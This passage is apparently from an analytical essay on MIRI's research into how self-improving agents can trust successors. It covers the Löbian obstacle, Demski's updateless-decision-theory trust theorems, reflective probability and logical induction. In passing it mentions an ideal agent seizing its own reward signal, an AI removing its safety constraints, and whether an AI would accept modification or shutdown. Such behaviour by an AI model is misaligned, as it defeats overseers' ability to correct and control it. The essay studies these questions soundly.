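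One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers suggested something along these lines in 2016, an AI with a modular structure that could improve some of its parts while they kept certain weak properties. Soares replied that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it didn't help. He was equally unpersuaded by the suggestion that designers could grant the AI a finite amount of self-trust, enough for many generations. MIRI did not have an arithmetical agent that would be ready to run once someone chose a large enough number. In his view, such fixes treated a symptom that MIRI was studying in order to find the underlying problem. That is a reasonable position for a theorist, but an engineer might be satisfied with treating the symptom, at least until the AI needs to improve the part of itself that judges improvements.

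Fallenstein also expected more from proof than "toy model" suggests. She thought a safe self-improving AI would prove theorems about all of its own components, though not about outside objects such as chairs. Her interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, was surprised, because formal verification was notoriously hard to scale up. She replied that future AIs would be smarter and would not get bored. She also thought people who designed an AI's way of thinking from scratch could give it intuitions about code that translate easily into proofs. Nobody designed large language models' way of thinking from scratch, so that last reason for optimism doesn't apply to them.

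### Beliefs that match reality

Christiano also answered Steinhardt in 2013, and his answer doesn't depend on a long chain of successors or unlimited computing. He wrote that, whether or not it is hard to predict one's own behaviour, nobody yet has a formal framework that captures reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". People reason this way all the time, and if some natural framework describes how they do it, then there is something interesting that nobody understands. He thought the record gave grounds for optimism that such a framework exists. He took Steinhardt to be arguing that if humans can do something, it can't be an important problem.

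Steinhardt agreed that this would be a bad argument but said he wasn't making it. He meant that human reasoning seems so unaffected by the problems Gödel's and Löb's theorems raise that the theorems are a strange place to start.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement pointed out that most AI systems don't reason about how they themselves will change. Their designers build in a rule that information is worth having. A more sophisticated agent would seek information because it expects to make better decisions with it. Suppose two reservoir controllers each order an extra rain gauge. The first does so because its program puts a fixed value on new data. The second does so because it expects its own forecasts to become more accurate and its valve settings to improve as a result. If the new gauge is broken or sits under a tree, the second controller has a reason to stop paying for it.

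Stating the second controller's reasoning in logic requires saying that its beliefs are true, or tend to be. But Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that a sufficiently powerful formal language can't define truth for its own sentences, because it would then contain a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is false". In the later essay on Arbital, Christiano called even the natural concept of truth "logically problematic". He also asked why an agent that can't trust its own reasoning should think that its own continued existence is valuable.

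This is the defenders' most secure argument, partly because they claim so little in it. It is compatible with Christiano's later view that stable self-improvement needs no separate work as a safety problem. The gap he described is in understanding, and it takes a further argument to show that a system will behave badly because its builders haven't filled it. People, for example, trusted their memories for a very long time without a theory of memory. In 2013 Christiano described his own work on the problem as plausibly, but not obviously, a significant contribution.

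### One design among ten billion

The LessWrong contributor Jonah Sinick accepted that the problem might be interesting but doubted that it would ever matter. In a comment under Yudkowsky's announcement, he wrote that one could also model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own scoring of positions. He asked why a model built on proofs should be more relevant than those, or than a dozen others he could make up. To justify the research, he argued, MIRI would have to show that its model was not just one of perhaps ten billion designs that people were about equally likely to build. Sinick thought it better to wait until the shape of real AI became clearer and then work out how to make that kind safe. Fallenstein replied to proposals like this that there might not be enough time by then.

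Yudkowsky replied that the ideas behind programs carry over even though every new program is different, so research doesn't depend on guessing one correct design out of ten billion. He said Sinick's argument would equally show that sixty years of AI research had achieved nothing. He would even welcome a paper on how one economy could build another while preserving its underlying prices, because it would be a new angle on the same question. He also cited AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Nobody can build AIXI, but its precise definition let critics say exactly what was wrong with it, such as that it would seize control of its own reward signal. Yudkowsky said that a list of five important properties his model lacked would count as a success for the paper.

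He has the better of this exchange, and one of Sinick's own examples supports him. Sinick compared AI research to early bridge-building, where engineers faced trillions of possible designs and narrowed them down by experiment. Once engineers learn that a material is too weak for any bridge, they can rule out every design that uses it, so one finding can apply to many designs. How far a finding applies depends on how many designs share the relevant feature. If one design in a hundred needs a general guarantee that its successor's conclusions are true, the obstacle affects a hundred million of Sinick's ten billion designs, but if none of the likely designs needs it, the obstacle affects nothing that anyone will build. The dispute therefore depends on the critics' second premise, that agents acting on estimates can do without the guarantee, and not on the total number of designs.

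Sinick did better as a forecaster. His tentative best guess was that the first general AI would consist of many interacting parts and have no mathematically defined utility function. Yudkowsky told Sinick he would like to send him off to read a standard AI textbook. He also speculated that Sinick might think safe AI would rest on principles with no utility function at all, and dismissed that as the kind of belief people pick up from popular books about "the wonderful chaos of neural networks". The field went on to build neural networks, and nobody writes a utility function into a large language model.

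By 2016 Yudkowsky had narrowed his claim about what carries over from the model to real AI. In an email that Soares attached to his comments on the reviews, Yudkowsky wrote that the benefit comes mainly from stating problems crisply enough for people to see that they are open, and then from the simple properties of a solution. He wrote that the complicated parts "will not carry over to real AIs later", and that where MIRI's solutions looked hard, MIRI was flailing around. On this view, the elaborate repairs to the 2013 model, such as parametric polymorphism, were never going to be used in a real system, and the lasting result is the statement of the problem.

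### What MIRI's researchers concluded later

Whether the work bore on the AI that companies actually built depends partly on what MIRI had hoped for. In the October 2013 strategy conversation, Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing a set of results to some arbitrary AI project thirty years later and making its system safe. He said the project would have to design for safety from the ground up. Muehlhauser added that the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and other narrow methods, which would look very different from a system designed with safety in mind. So MIRI's leaders already suspected that the first powerful systems would be the kind their results were least likely to help. MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* compares the research to asking how to fire a cannonball into orbit around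 a perfectly round, airless Earth. Answering that question helps people who are going to design a rocket, and MIRI's research was similarly meant for people who would design an AI for safety from the start. Soares hoped in 2016 that basic research could lead to that kind of AI being built first, but this did not happen.

MIRI's later accounts of its work are gloomy. From 2013 it mainly studied "agent foundations", the theory of how ideal agents reason, which includes the tiling work. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) judged that the whole field had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI", and put policy and public communication ahead of research. It added that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer think people should attempt the technical problem at their present level of intelligence and would rather see human intelligence enhanced first. Soares's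 December 2020 remark that a research push had "largely failed" was about a more engineering-heavy programme that began in 2017, not the tiling work. According to MIRI's end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024), the cuts to its alignment research came in late 2020 and 2021.

MIRI mostly cites lack of time. It had become more pessimistic that technical research could succeed before smarter-than-human AI arrived, unless governments slowed AI development. This explanation is compatible with the gap being real and important, but we would also expect to hear it if the research had been misdirected. MIRI's updates don't settle which was the case.

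Yudkowsky and Soares still worry about self-modification, but they now explain the worry largely without formal logic. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that examines one of its own drives and replaces it with a more efficient calculation of what new information is worth. Such reflection could take the AI further from anything people would value. This AI easily approves the wrong changes to itself, which is nearly the reverse of the 2013 difficulty, where the proof-based agent can't approve a successor that deserves its trust.

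In the 2026 discussion under *What just happened*, a LessWrong retrospective on AI alignment, an early contributor to agent foundations wrote that it doesn't have much connection to the alignment of the AIs now under development, and called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. The paper on Löbian cooperation, in which programs use Löb's theorem to cooperate with one another, credits this contributor with its main result. Another commenter thought intelligence was too complicated for theories like those of physics. Others replied that motion must have looked hopelessly complicated before Newton, and that hardly anyone has seriously tried to find such a theory of intelligence.

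The retrospective's author wrote in the same thread that AI developers have come much closer to general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If so, the critics were wrong to expect that developers would have to understand self-trust to build capable systems, and whatever gap the 2013 model exposed is still there. But his observation also counts against the chess comparison, since developers built the capable systems without closing that gap.

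## The case for keeping the question and dropping the logic

Abram Demski, who wrote *Understanding Trust* with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, has given up the 2013 model's tools but still studies its question of when one agent can trust another. In a late 2024 post titled *Seeking Collaborators*, he wrote that, of the people who had worked on tiling, he knew of no one else who still did. When a reader asked how much the Löbian obstacle mattered, he answered that he had "lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling".

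Part of his reason is that solutions to the logical problem look suspicious. A fair example is the number k in parametric polymorphism, which the agent can never prove is above zero. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough without such devices, and that maximizing expected value better describes how agents behave. He still expects something like Löb's theorem to matter when agents cooperate, though he hopes a related result, Payor's Lemma, can replace it.

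He also thinks that proving a safety condition for every action, as the logical approach tried to do, is a worse aim than proving safety properties of the system as a whole. He would then prove, under reasonable assumptions, that the system will keep those properties, and check what happens if the assumptions are slightly false. A reservoir controller of the 2013 kind must prove, for each valve movement, that the reservoir never overflows, and it can't do so if its axioms allow a pump even a tiny chance of failing at the wrong moment. A whole-system result might be that the yearly chance of an overflow stays below one in a million and that the controller has no incentive to change whatever keeps it there. This is easier to achieve but less strict, since a low overall risk can still allow a rare action that is very dangerous.

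Demski keeps the question because an AI that would remove its safety constraints given the chance is effectively in conflict with its makers, who must then never give it that chance. He thinks it is wise to build constraints that the AI would choose to keep, even if nobody plans to let it modify itself.

### Trust without a proof

Demski and colleagues ask for less than the 2013 model, in which a parent had to prove that its successor would serve the goal. They define trust as one decision-maker not preferring to modify another when given the opportunity. The two can be one AI at different moments, two separate AIs, or an AI and a person. This trust depends on which modifications are possible, so an agent may trust its later self when the only alternatives are worse programs and stop trusting it when a better one becomes available.

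An agent needs beliefs about itself to reason about its later self, and probability theory at first had no good way to represent them. Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein later supplied a probabilistic tool called the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that lets a program look ahead to the output of any program, including its own. Demski points out in *Seeking Collaborators* that this makes trust too easy, because it removes the unpredictability that makes Vingean reflection hard.

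*Understanding Trust* is about agents that use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. The usual illustration is a fair coin toss run by Omega, who predicts people perfectly. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays you $100, but only if you would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss, committing to pay is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $10, and you should refuse according to the two most popular decision theories. An agent that follows either theory would therefore want to modify itself before the toss so that it would pay, while a UDT agent would pay without modification.

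UDT is thus a natural candidate for an agent that would choose not to modify itself. But in an earlier post, *In Defense of Open Minded UDT*, Demski called this a conjecture because he knew of no theorem establishing it.

UDT 1.1, one of two versions of UDT that Dai proposed, chooses a whole policy at once, meaning an action for every observation the agent might make. Demski and colleagues show in a few lines that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend only on what an agent does and not on how it thinks. A world that punished programs for being written in C++ would be unfair. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another that behaves the same outwardly without it, and in a fair world the two do equally well. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything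 in one enormous calculation and so never has to trust a later decision.

UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time without knowing what it would choose on other observations, so it faces the question of whether to trust those other choices. The paper's main theorem is about this version.

### Five assumptions and seven lines

At each observation, a UDT 1.0 agent uses its original beliefs to calculate the expected utility of each available action, then takes the action with the highest expected utility. The theorem rests on five assumptions and concerns an agent that makes one choice now and another later, and that can also modify itself now to determine the later choice. (The mathematics doesn't formally involve time, but "now" and "later" make it easier to follow.)

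1. Limited Self-Modification: a rewiring action fixes the agent's choice at exactly one other observation, and the choice it fixes is not itself a rewiring.
2. Fine-Grained Fairness: rewiring is worth exactly as much as going through the same outward motions without rewiring, given that the agent would make the fixed choice anyway. A robot that solders its own circuits does no better than one that only pretends to, if both then behave alike.
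3. Faith in Joint Argmax: an argmax is the option with the highest score. Suppose the agent scores every pair of actions, one for now and one for later. It must expect at least as much from "my later action will be the one in the best pair" as it expects from the best pair when someone names both actions.
4. Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the later action which scores highest by itself is also the one in the best pair.
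5. Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will choose by the UDT 1.0 rule, though it needn't know which action the rule will select.

Demski and colleagues use a button-pressing puzzle to show how UDT 1.0 can go wrong, and the same puzzle works as an example here. An experimenter asks the agent to press a green or a red button, erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is now the second try, and asks again. Pressing green twice earns $10, pressing red twice earns $5, and a mixture earns nothing. The agent therefore has two possible observations (first try and second try) and two actions. Suppose the agent is certain that it will press green on the second try. Suppose also that on the first try it has an extra "rewiring" action, which presses green and forces the agent to press red next time. The proof compares this action with the ordinary ones in seven lines.

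1. Pressing green and rewiring for red is worth $0, because the presses won't match.
2. By Fine-Grained Fairness, that equals the value of pressing green now and red later anyway, $0.
3. This is at most the value of the best first press, given red later. That is $5, for two reds.
4. This in turn is at most the value of the best pair, $10.
5. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best first press, given that the second press will be "whichever one is in the best pair". That is still $10.
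6. By Action Coordination, the agent can replace the words in quotation marks with "whichever one my rule selects on the second try".
7. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already knew that its rule would select the second press, so it can drop the condition. What remains is the value of the best ordinary first press, $10.

The rewiring action is therefore worth no more than an ordinary press. The same seven lines work for any other rewiring of this limited kind. If the action forces green, every line comes to $10 and the agent is indifferent. The theorem allows this because it rules out only a strict preference for rewiring.

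In the last three lines, the agent relies on a later choice because of the rule that will produce it, without having to specify what the choice will be. Christiano complained in 2013 that no formal framework captured reasoning of roughly this form. The theorem provides one, but only under added assumptions.

### What the assumptions cost

Assuming Action Coordination has a drawback when the agent is less sure what it will do. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other press will be red, whatever it does now. Green is then worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 and red 0.8 × $5 = $4, so it presses red. It reasons the same way on the other try and leaves with $5. A rewiring action that made both presses green would be worth $10, so the agent would take it and would be right to do so. Action Coordination excludes this case, so the theorem doesn't cover one of the situations in which an agent most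 needs to change.

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that its other press will be green. Pressing green then has an expected value of $9 and pressing red 50 cents, so it presses green both times and earns the full $10. Yet it values rewiring at $10, so it would pay up to $1 to lock in a choice it was going to make anyway. Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure both require complete certainty, and an agent with a little self-doubt will want to rewire itself.

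Demski and colleagues are most worried about the Faith in Joint Argmax assumption. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. A logically omniscient agent, which knows every consequence of its beliefs, can easily meet this assumption because it has in effect already finished the calculation, but no real agent has. The proof also requires the agent to have beliefs about its own expectations, and the framework they cite for handling those beliefs without contradiction isn't computationally feasible.

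Fairness is open to question too. A commenter on *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* thought Demski's conjecture was probably false for the version of UDT that treats its own actions as evidence, because the agent's decision at the first step differs from its later one. If so, choosing to rewire itself to cooperate could give the agent different evidence than simply cooperating would, for example about what similar agents will do. The Fine-Grained Fairness assumption treats the two as equal.

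One set of idealizations has largely replaced another. Instead of fixed axioms, the agent has fixed original beliefs, which it never revises when it evaluates an action. Instead of a goal sentence, it has a utility function, which is no easier to find in a language model. Instead of unlimited time to search for proofs, it knows how every calculation will come out. UDT is also a demanding ideal. Demski's *Coherent Care* (2026) describes an agent that can see that a large box is empty and a small one has money in it. Under UDT, the agent leaves the small box alone because the large box is full for agents who would do so.

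The later decision-maker in the theorem is also no smarter than the earlier one. It has the same original beliefs and the same rule, and differs only in what it has observed. The theorem shows how an agent can rely on an equal without being obstructed by Löb's theorem, but how it could rely on a more capable successor is still an open question.

Even so, the exchange is a good one. A nearly complete proof is useless to the 2013 agent, but the newer theorem still helps when its assumptions are only nearly true, because one can calculate the resulting loss, such as the dollar lost to 10% doubt in the button game.

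### When any action might disturb the agent

*Understanding Trust* treats rewiring actions as a separate class, with known effects that are certain to occur. This is unrealistic, and it repeats the sharp distinction between self-modification and other actions that Jacob Steinhardt had objected to in the 2013 model. Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), removes the distinction by having the agent assign every action some chance of disrupting its computation. For example, a reservoir controller that opens a valve may flood the room that houses its computer.

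In the button game, suppose the first press has a 2% chance of scrambling the agent's circuits, so that the second press becomes a coin toss. If the agent is sure that it would otherwise press green again, pressing green now is worth 0.98 × $10 + 0.02 × $5 = $9.90, ten cents less than without the risk of scrambling. If it expected its later self to follow green with red, an undisturbed second press would be worth nothing and a scrambled one $5, so it would prefer to be scrambled. On this account, an agent trusts itself if it counts interference with its later choices as a loss, and nobody has to decide in advance which actions are self-modifications.

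The paper's title comes from an idea of Scott Garrabrant's, who heard Demski speak on the earlier theorem and suggested that instances of a UDT agent might communicate. In the button game, a message from the first try to the second ("press green") could replace rewiring and leave the later self free to decide. In his writing notes, posted as abramdemski (2025), Demski says that his first informal proof sketch was incorrect and that he threw away several drafts, using Claude 4 as an experiment to help with the details. He regards the finished paper as an incremental improvement. It makes self-modification more realistic, but an agent that allows for hardware accidents can still need implausible knowledge of its own future calculations.

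### Attempts to do without omniscience

Limited computing causes particular trouble for UDT, because a UDT agent acts on its original beliefs. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Its earliest beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent that kept using them would be acting on the beliefs it held when it knew least.

Demski and colleagues illustrate their goal with a variant of Omega's game in which the coin has an unknown bias and you watch some practice tosses first. If Omega considers only what you would do after the tosses you actually saw, you should pay when you estimate the chance of heads at less than 10/11, because the expected gain from the $100 then exceeds the expected loss from the $10. If Omega instead averages over everything you might have seen, you should ignore the practice tosses and treat the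 coin as fair. A UDT agent therefore behaves as if it had learned from evidence wherever doing so is useful. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, so that a bad starting point does little harm, but they don't yet know how to achieve this.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as an observation when an agent learns something just by thinking. One proposal is to count the agent's entire state of belief. A full description of that state is far too large for the agent's current beliefs to cover, and Sam Eisenstat has devised extra rules for beliefs about statements that large. Other problems remain. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier produced a version of UDT for agents with limited computation, but it was not a very good one, and they did not produce a tiling theorem.

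*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an informal, unsigned note from 2026, examines how much a mistake matters. Suppose Faith in Joint Argmax fails slightly, so that the agent undervalues the later choice by up to a small amount ε. The proof uses this assumption only once, and the steps around it don't change the size of the error, so the agent's preference for rewiring can't exceed ε. Errors in Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure add to this limit in a similar way.

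The note then lets the agent learn, using a theory of bounded rationality by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer. The agent repeatedly faces the same pair of choices and tests hypotheses about how much reward each pair yields. Averaged over all the rounds so far, the errors shrink towards zero, and so does any preference for rewiring.

This works only if the agent's choice at one observation is not evidence about its choice at the other. The note gives an example of how it fails otherwise. One action yields 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the other choice, and a second action yields 0.8 or 0.1. The first is better either way. But if taking the first is evidence that the other choice will be the bad one, and taking the second is evidence that it will be the good one, the agent values them at 0.2 and 0.8 and prefers the worse action. Independence is a strong assumption for an agent that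 makes both choices by the same rule. In the button game, for example, pressing green now is strong evidence that the agent will press green later.

The note describes two ways around this. The agent can check that the action it takes is the best one whatever its other choice turns out to be. It then leaves itself alone, but may miss the best overall result. Or it can commit to trying every combination of ordinary actions forever, at longer and longer intervals. It then needs no assumption about how its choices are related, and it never has to try an irreversible rewiring, because Fine-Grained Fairness lets an ordinary pair of actions stand in for one. But a reservoir controller with this commitment would have to keep opening the inlet during floods. Exploring is also no use, according to the note, to an agent that decides only once.

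An agent's average error can tend to zero even if it never stops making mistakes. For example, an agent that errs on rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on makes only seven mistakes in its first million rounds, but it will always make another. If one of those mistakes is a permanent rewiring, the agent may have no later rounds in which to learn from it. Demski and colleagues expect some limit of this kind even in the most realistic theorems, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in any finite time. The discussion under *Seeking Collaborators* includes a related warning that one can't judge a learning system only by what it converges to, because interesting systems take too long to converge.

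The note therefore requires repeated choices instead of an omniscient agent. This is an improvement for choices that an agent makes every day, but building a successor is seldom one of them.

### From AI trusting AI to people trusting AI

Demski wants the same mathematics to cover people. If the earlier decision-maker is a person and the later one is an AI, the question is whether the people who built the AI would have reason to wish they had built it differently. If the roles are reversed, the question is whether the AI would let people modify it or shut it down. Demski and colleagues suggest that the question of people trusting AI may be even more important than the question of AI trusting AI, which helps to preserve good properties but doesn't identify them.

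The 2025 theorem doesn't carry over to a person deciding whether to trust an AI. Its seven-line proof uses one set of beliefs and one utility function throughout, so the agent trusts a later self that wants what it wants and starts from the same beliefs. To reason this way about an AI, a person would have to be certain that it chooses whatever she would rate highest by her own beliefs and values, which is what she was trying to find out. The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent that is wrong about the world, since an agent with foolish beliefs and bad aims can satisfy all five assumptions and still trust its later self.

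Demski saw this limit before the paper came out. In *Seeking Collaborators* he wrote that researchers might fully solve the problem of limited computing without learning much about when people can trust AI, because that work mainly concerns AIs whose values are fully specified. He planned to study uncertainty about values next. In existing models, such as Stuart Russell's, an AI learns what people want by assisting them. These models assume that people know their own values, and Demski wanted to allow for people who are still working them out.

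Demski's plans have since moved further from updateless decision theory (UDT). On *Abram Demski*, his page for recruiting students to the MATS research mentoring programme, he writes that he has given questions about perfecting decision theory lower priority so that he can model something closer to what happens in leading AI companies. His agents now revise their beliefs in the ordinary way. One logical inductor (a reasoner that uses logical induction) represents human scientific and philosophical progress, a second represents progress in AI, and he asks when one should trust the other. *What Comes with Cheap Math*, a 2026 post on doing this mathematics with the help of Claude 4.8, describes the setup as a partial model of when recursive self-improvement goes well or badly.

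This brings Demski close to Christiano, who thought an agent should trust a successor based on evidence, as it would a wise colleague. They still differ over whether the question needs separate work. Christiano expected developers to learn what they needed while building capable AI. Demski holds that a safety technique is only as good as the argument for it, that the best current arguments are highly informal, and that somebody has to write down the assumptions behind those arguments and connect them.

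Demski and colleagues write that tiling theorems have "a long way to go" before they can offer significant practical advice on trust between AIs, trust between AIs and people, or rationality in general. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski slightly qualified this by saying he meant advice that isn't already obvious. He suspected that so few people work on the problem partly because many expect powerful AI to arrive before the theorems can offer such advice.

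## Whether the obstacle returns with probabilities and limited computation

Demski's theorem replaces proofs with expected values, but it assumes an agent that already knows the result of every calculation. A real agent has to guess at some mathematical facts, including facts about its own program, and the defenders expected Löb's difficulty to return there. In her 2013 interview with MIRI, Fallenstein placed Löb's theorem in a family of results about self-reference, along with Tarski's result on truth and Alan Turing's proof that no single program can tell, for every program, whether it will run forever. She said that similar arguments defeat "simple-minded ways of doing probabilistic reasoning", so she doubted that switching from proofs to probabilities would be enough to remove the problem.

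The critics' argument requires the obstacle to disappear, or become too small to matter, when an agent reasons with probabilities and limited computation. Their second premise is that an agent acting on estimates doesn't need a general statement that its successor's conclusions are true. That premise is doubtful if a theorem like Löb's also applies to probabilistic reasoning.

### A sentence about its own probability

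Suppose a system assigns a probability to every sentence in its language, and the language is rich enough to describe those probabilities. Gödel numbering then lets us construct a sentence G that is equivalent to "the probability of G is below one half". Suppose also that the system represents its own probabilities exactly. If a sentence has a probability below one half, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does, and likewise if the probability is one half or more.

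The system cannot consistently assign any probability to G. If G's probability is below one half, the system is certain of that. G is equivalent to that claim, so the system is also certain of G, and G has probability 1. If G's probability is one half or more, the system is certain of that too, so it is certain that G is false, and G has probability 0. Fallenstein was therefore right about the simple-minded version. No system like this can know its own probabilities exactly, however much computing power it has.

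A weather forecaster who reports whole percentages is asked how likely it is that her answer to this very question will be below 50%. If she always answers 49%, the statement is always true, and if she always answers 50%, it is always false, so either answer is badly wrong. She can avoid this by tossing a coin to choose between the two. The statement is then true half the time and both answers are within one percentage point of correct, but she can no longer know in advance exactly what she will answer.

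Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász used a similar idea in "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", which MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Their system knows its own probabilities to any precision short of perfect. The blog post *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* gives their reflection principle in two clauses, which hold for every sentence φ and every fraction a:

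- If P(φ) > a, then P("P(φ) > a") = 1.
- If P(φ) < a, then P("P(φ) < a") = 1.

Outside the quotation marks, P is the actual assignment of probabilities, while inside them it is the system's own symbol for that assignment. Neither clause applies when P(φ) is exactly a, and this exception lets G have a probability without contradiction. A probability below one half still leads to a contradiction by the second clause, and one above one half by the first, so G must have a probability of exactly one half. The system is certain that this probability is above 0.4999 and below 0.5001, but it assigns a probability of one half to the claim that it is below 0.5.

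Christiano and his co-authors proved that there is an assignment of this kind that also obeys the ordinary rules. Anything the background theory proves has probability 1, anything it disproves has probability 0, and the probability of φ is the sum of the probabilities of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ". Their proof matches each assignment P with the set of assignments that describe P correctly to any finite precision. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some P belongs to its own set, which means that it describes itself correctly.

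### What the reflection principle leaves out

Such a system can prove the probabilistic version of a sentence that T, the theory the 2013 agent reasons in, cannot prove. Unless T is inconsistent, it can't prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". The probabilistic version is "if this system's probability for 0 = 1 is at least 90%, then 0 = 1". A system that can prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1 can prove this easily. It proves that 0 = 1 is false, so it can prove that its probability for 0 = 1 is well below 90%, and a conditional with a false "if" part is true. It doesn't follow that 0 = 1. The most direct translation of Löb's theorem into probabilities is therefore false, which supports Armstrong and the critics.

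This still gives an agent much less than it needs to approve a successor. For one thing, the reflection principle is about a system's knowledge of its own probabilities, and a system can know those well while being wrong about the world. A reservoir controller that assigns 99% to "the inlet is closed" can be certain that it assigns about 99% to that sentence even when the inlet is open. To approve a successor, the controller needs some reason to think that the sentences the successor assigns 99% are mostly true.

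The system also can't rely on its own reflection principle. Consider a sentence H that amounts to "the probability of H is less than 1". If H had probability less than 1, the principle's second clause would make the system certain of this, and so certain of H, which would give H probability 1. H must therefore have probability 1. But if the system were certain that its probabilities obey the reflection principle and the ordinary rules, it could follow the same argument and become certain that H has probability 1. It would then be certain that H is false, so H would have probability 0, which is a contradiction.

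The system is certain of H, so it is certain that the probability of H is less than 1. It can also infer that this would be impossible if its probabilities obeyed both the principle and the ordinary rules. It therefore wrongly concludes that they don't, rather than merely being uncertain whether they do. Such an agent is reliable about each of its individual probabilities but denies the general statement that would let it trust a successor built in the same way. This problem is closely related to the Löbian obstacle, and it arises without any rule about acting only on proofs.

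H also causes trouble with ordinary arithmetic. The system is certain that the probability of H is less than 1, but also that it is more than 0.9, more than 0.99, and so on. It must therefore believe that the gap between this probability and 1 is larger than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. Such a gap requires whole numbers larger than all of 1, 2, 3 and the rest. The post *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every assignment satisfying the principle and the ordinary rules gives all its probability to versions of arithmetic with these extra numbers. The cause is a requirement called countable additivity, which lets one add up probabilities over an endless list of cases. The post constructs an alternative that drops this requirement, uses only ordinary numbers and has many of the other desired properties.

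The extra numbers matter for the procrastination paradox, in which an agent keeps leaving a button for its later self to press. An agent that believes in moments after all the ordinary ones could be certain that the button gets pressed at some time, and also certain, for each moment that will ever arrive, that nobody presses it then.

Finally, Christiano and his co-authors proved that their assignment exists but didn't give a way to compute it, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. Probability lets an agent come as close as it likes to exact self-knowledge on any given question, which weakens the obstacle considerably but doesn't remove it.

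### Approvals that can lapse

The 2013 draft raised another problem with probabilities, unrelated to self-reference. If T proves that an action serves the goal, then T with extra axioms proves it too, because the old proof is still valid. A probability, by contrast, can fall when new evidence arrives.

Suppose a reservoir controller approves a successor only if it is more than 95% sure that the successor's design is sound. It is 99% sure about one proposed successor, so it switches that successor on. A warning light has a 1% chance of coming on in the first week if the design is sound and a 50% chance if it is flawed. The light comes on. The prior probability of a sound design and a light was 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and that of a flawed design and a light was 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The probability of a sound design is now 0.0099 / 0.0149, or about 66%, so the controller would no longer approve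 the successor.

This affects the argument for building a successor as well as the decision afterwards. The 2013 agent needed to infer "the action serves the goal" from "the successor has a proof that the action serves the goal". With probabilities, the corresponding inference is from "the successor is 95% sure that the action is safe" to "the action is 95% likely to be safe". Suppose the parent knows that gauge 4 is broken and the successor doesn't. The successor reads gauge 4 and becomes 95% sure that the inlet can stay open. The parent should not become 95% sure too, because it knows that the reading is unreliable. If the successor had a sound proof, nothing else the parent knew could undermine it.

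The obvious remedy is to give the successor all the parent's evidence. If the two also start from the same beliefs and both revise them by the ordinary rules of probability, the parent can use the successor's confidence as its own. The parent's present probability is then the average of the probabilities it might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. In the example, there is a 1.5% chance that the light comes on and the figure drops to 66%, and a 98.5% chance that it stays off and the figure rises to about 99.5%, which average out to 99%. The controller can approve the successor today even though there is a small chance that it will regret this next week.

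But a falling probability is useful only if the controller can still switch the successor off. If the successor has already replaced it, the controller can no longer act on the new estimate and should have required more than 95% before approving. Revisable beliefs therefore make irreversible approvals more dangerous than they looked in the 2013 model, where an approval never expired.

But the permanence of proofs gives little protection to an agent that deals with pumps and rainfall. Suppose one of its axioms is "pump 3 works", and a correct sensor reading later adds the axiom "pump 3 does not work". The proof that relied on pump 3 remains valid, but the theory now contains a contradiction and so proves everything, including that every valve setting is safe. A controller whose confidence drops from 99% to 66% responds to such a reading much better. Giving up proof does bring this problem,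 but the problem arises from any learning from evidence and has nothing to do with Löb's theorem.

### Trusting a self that has thought for longer

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at MIRI, 2016) gives a computable method of reasoning with probabilities, which it treats as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 30%, anyone may buy or sell its share for 30 cents. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly works through proofs and outputs the results.

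The reasoner's opponents are traders, programs that look at each day's prices and place orders. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in reasonable time (technically, polynomial time) can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. Suppose a fast program can generate an endless list of true sentences whose proofs are very long. If the reasoner kept pricing them well below $1, a trader could keep buying them and wait for the proofs. So the reasoner has to learn the pattern, and it will then price new sentences on the list near $1 long before anybody proves them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of them.

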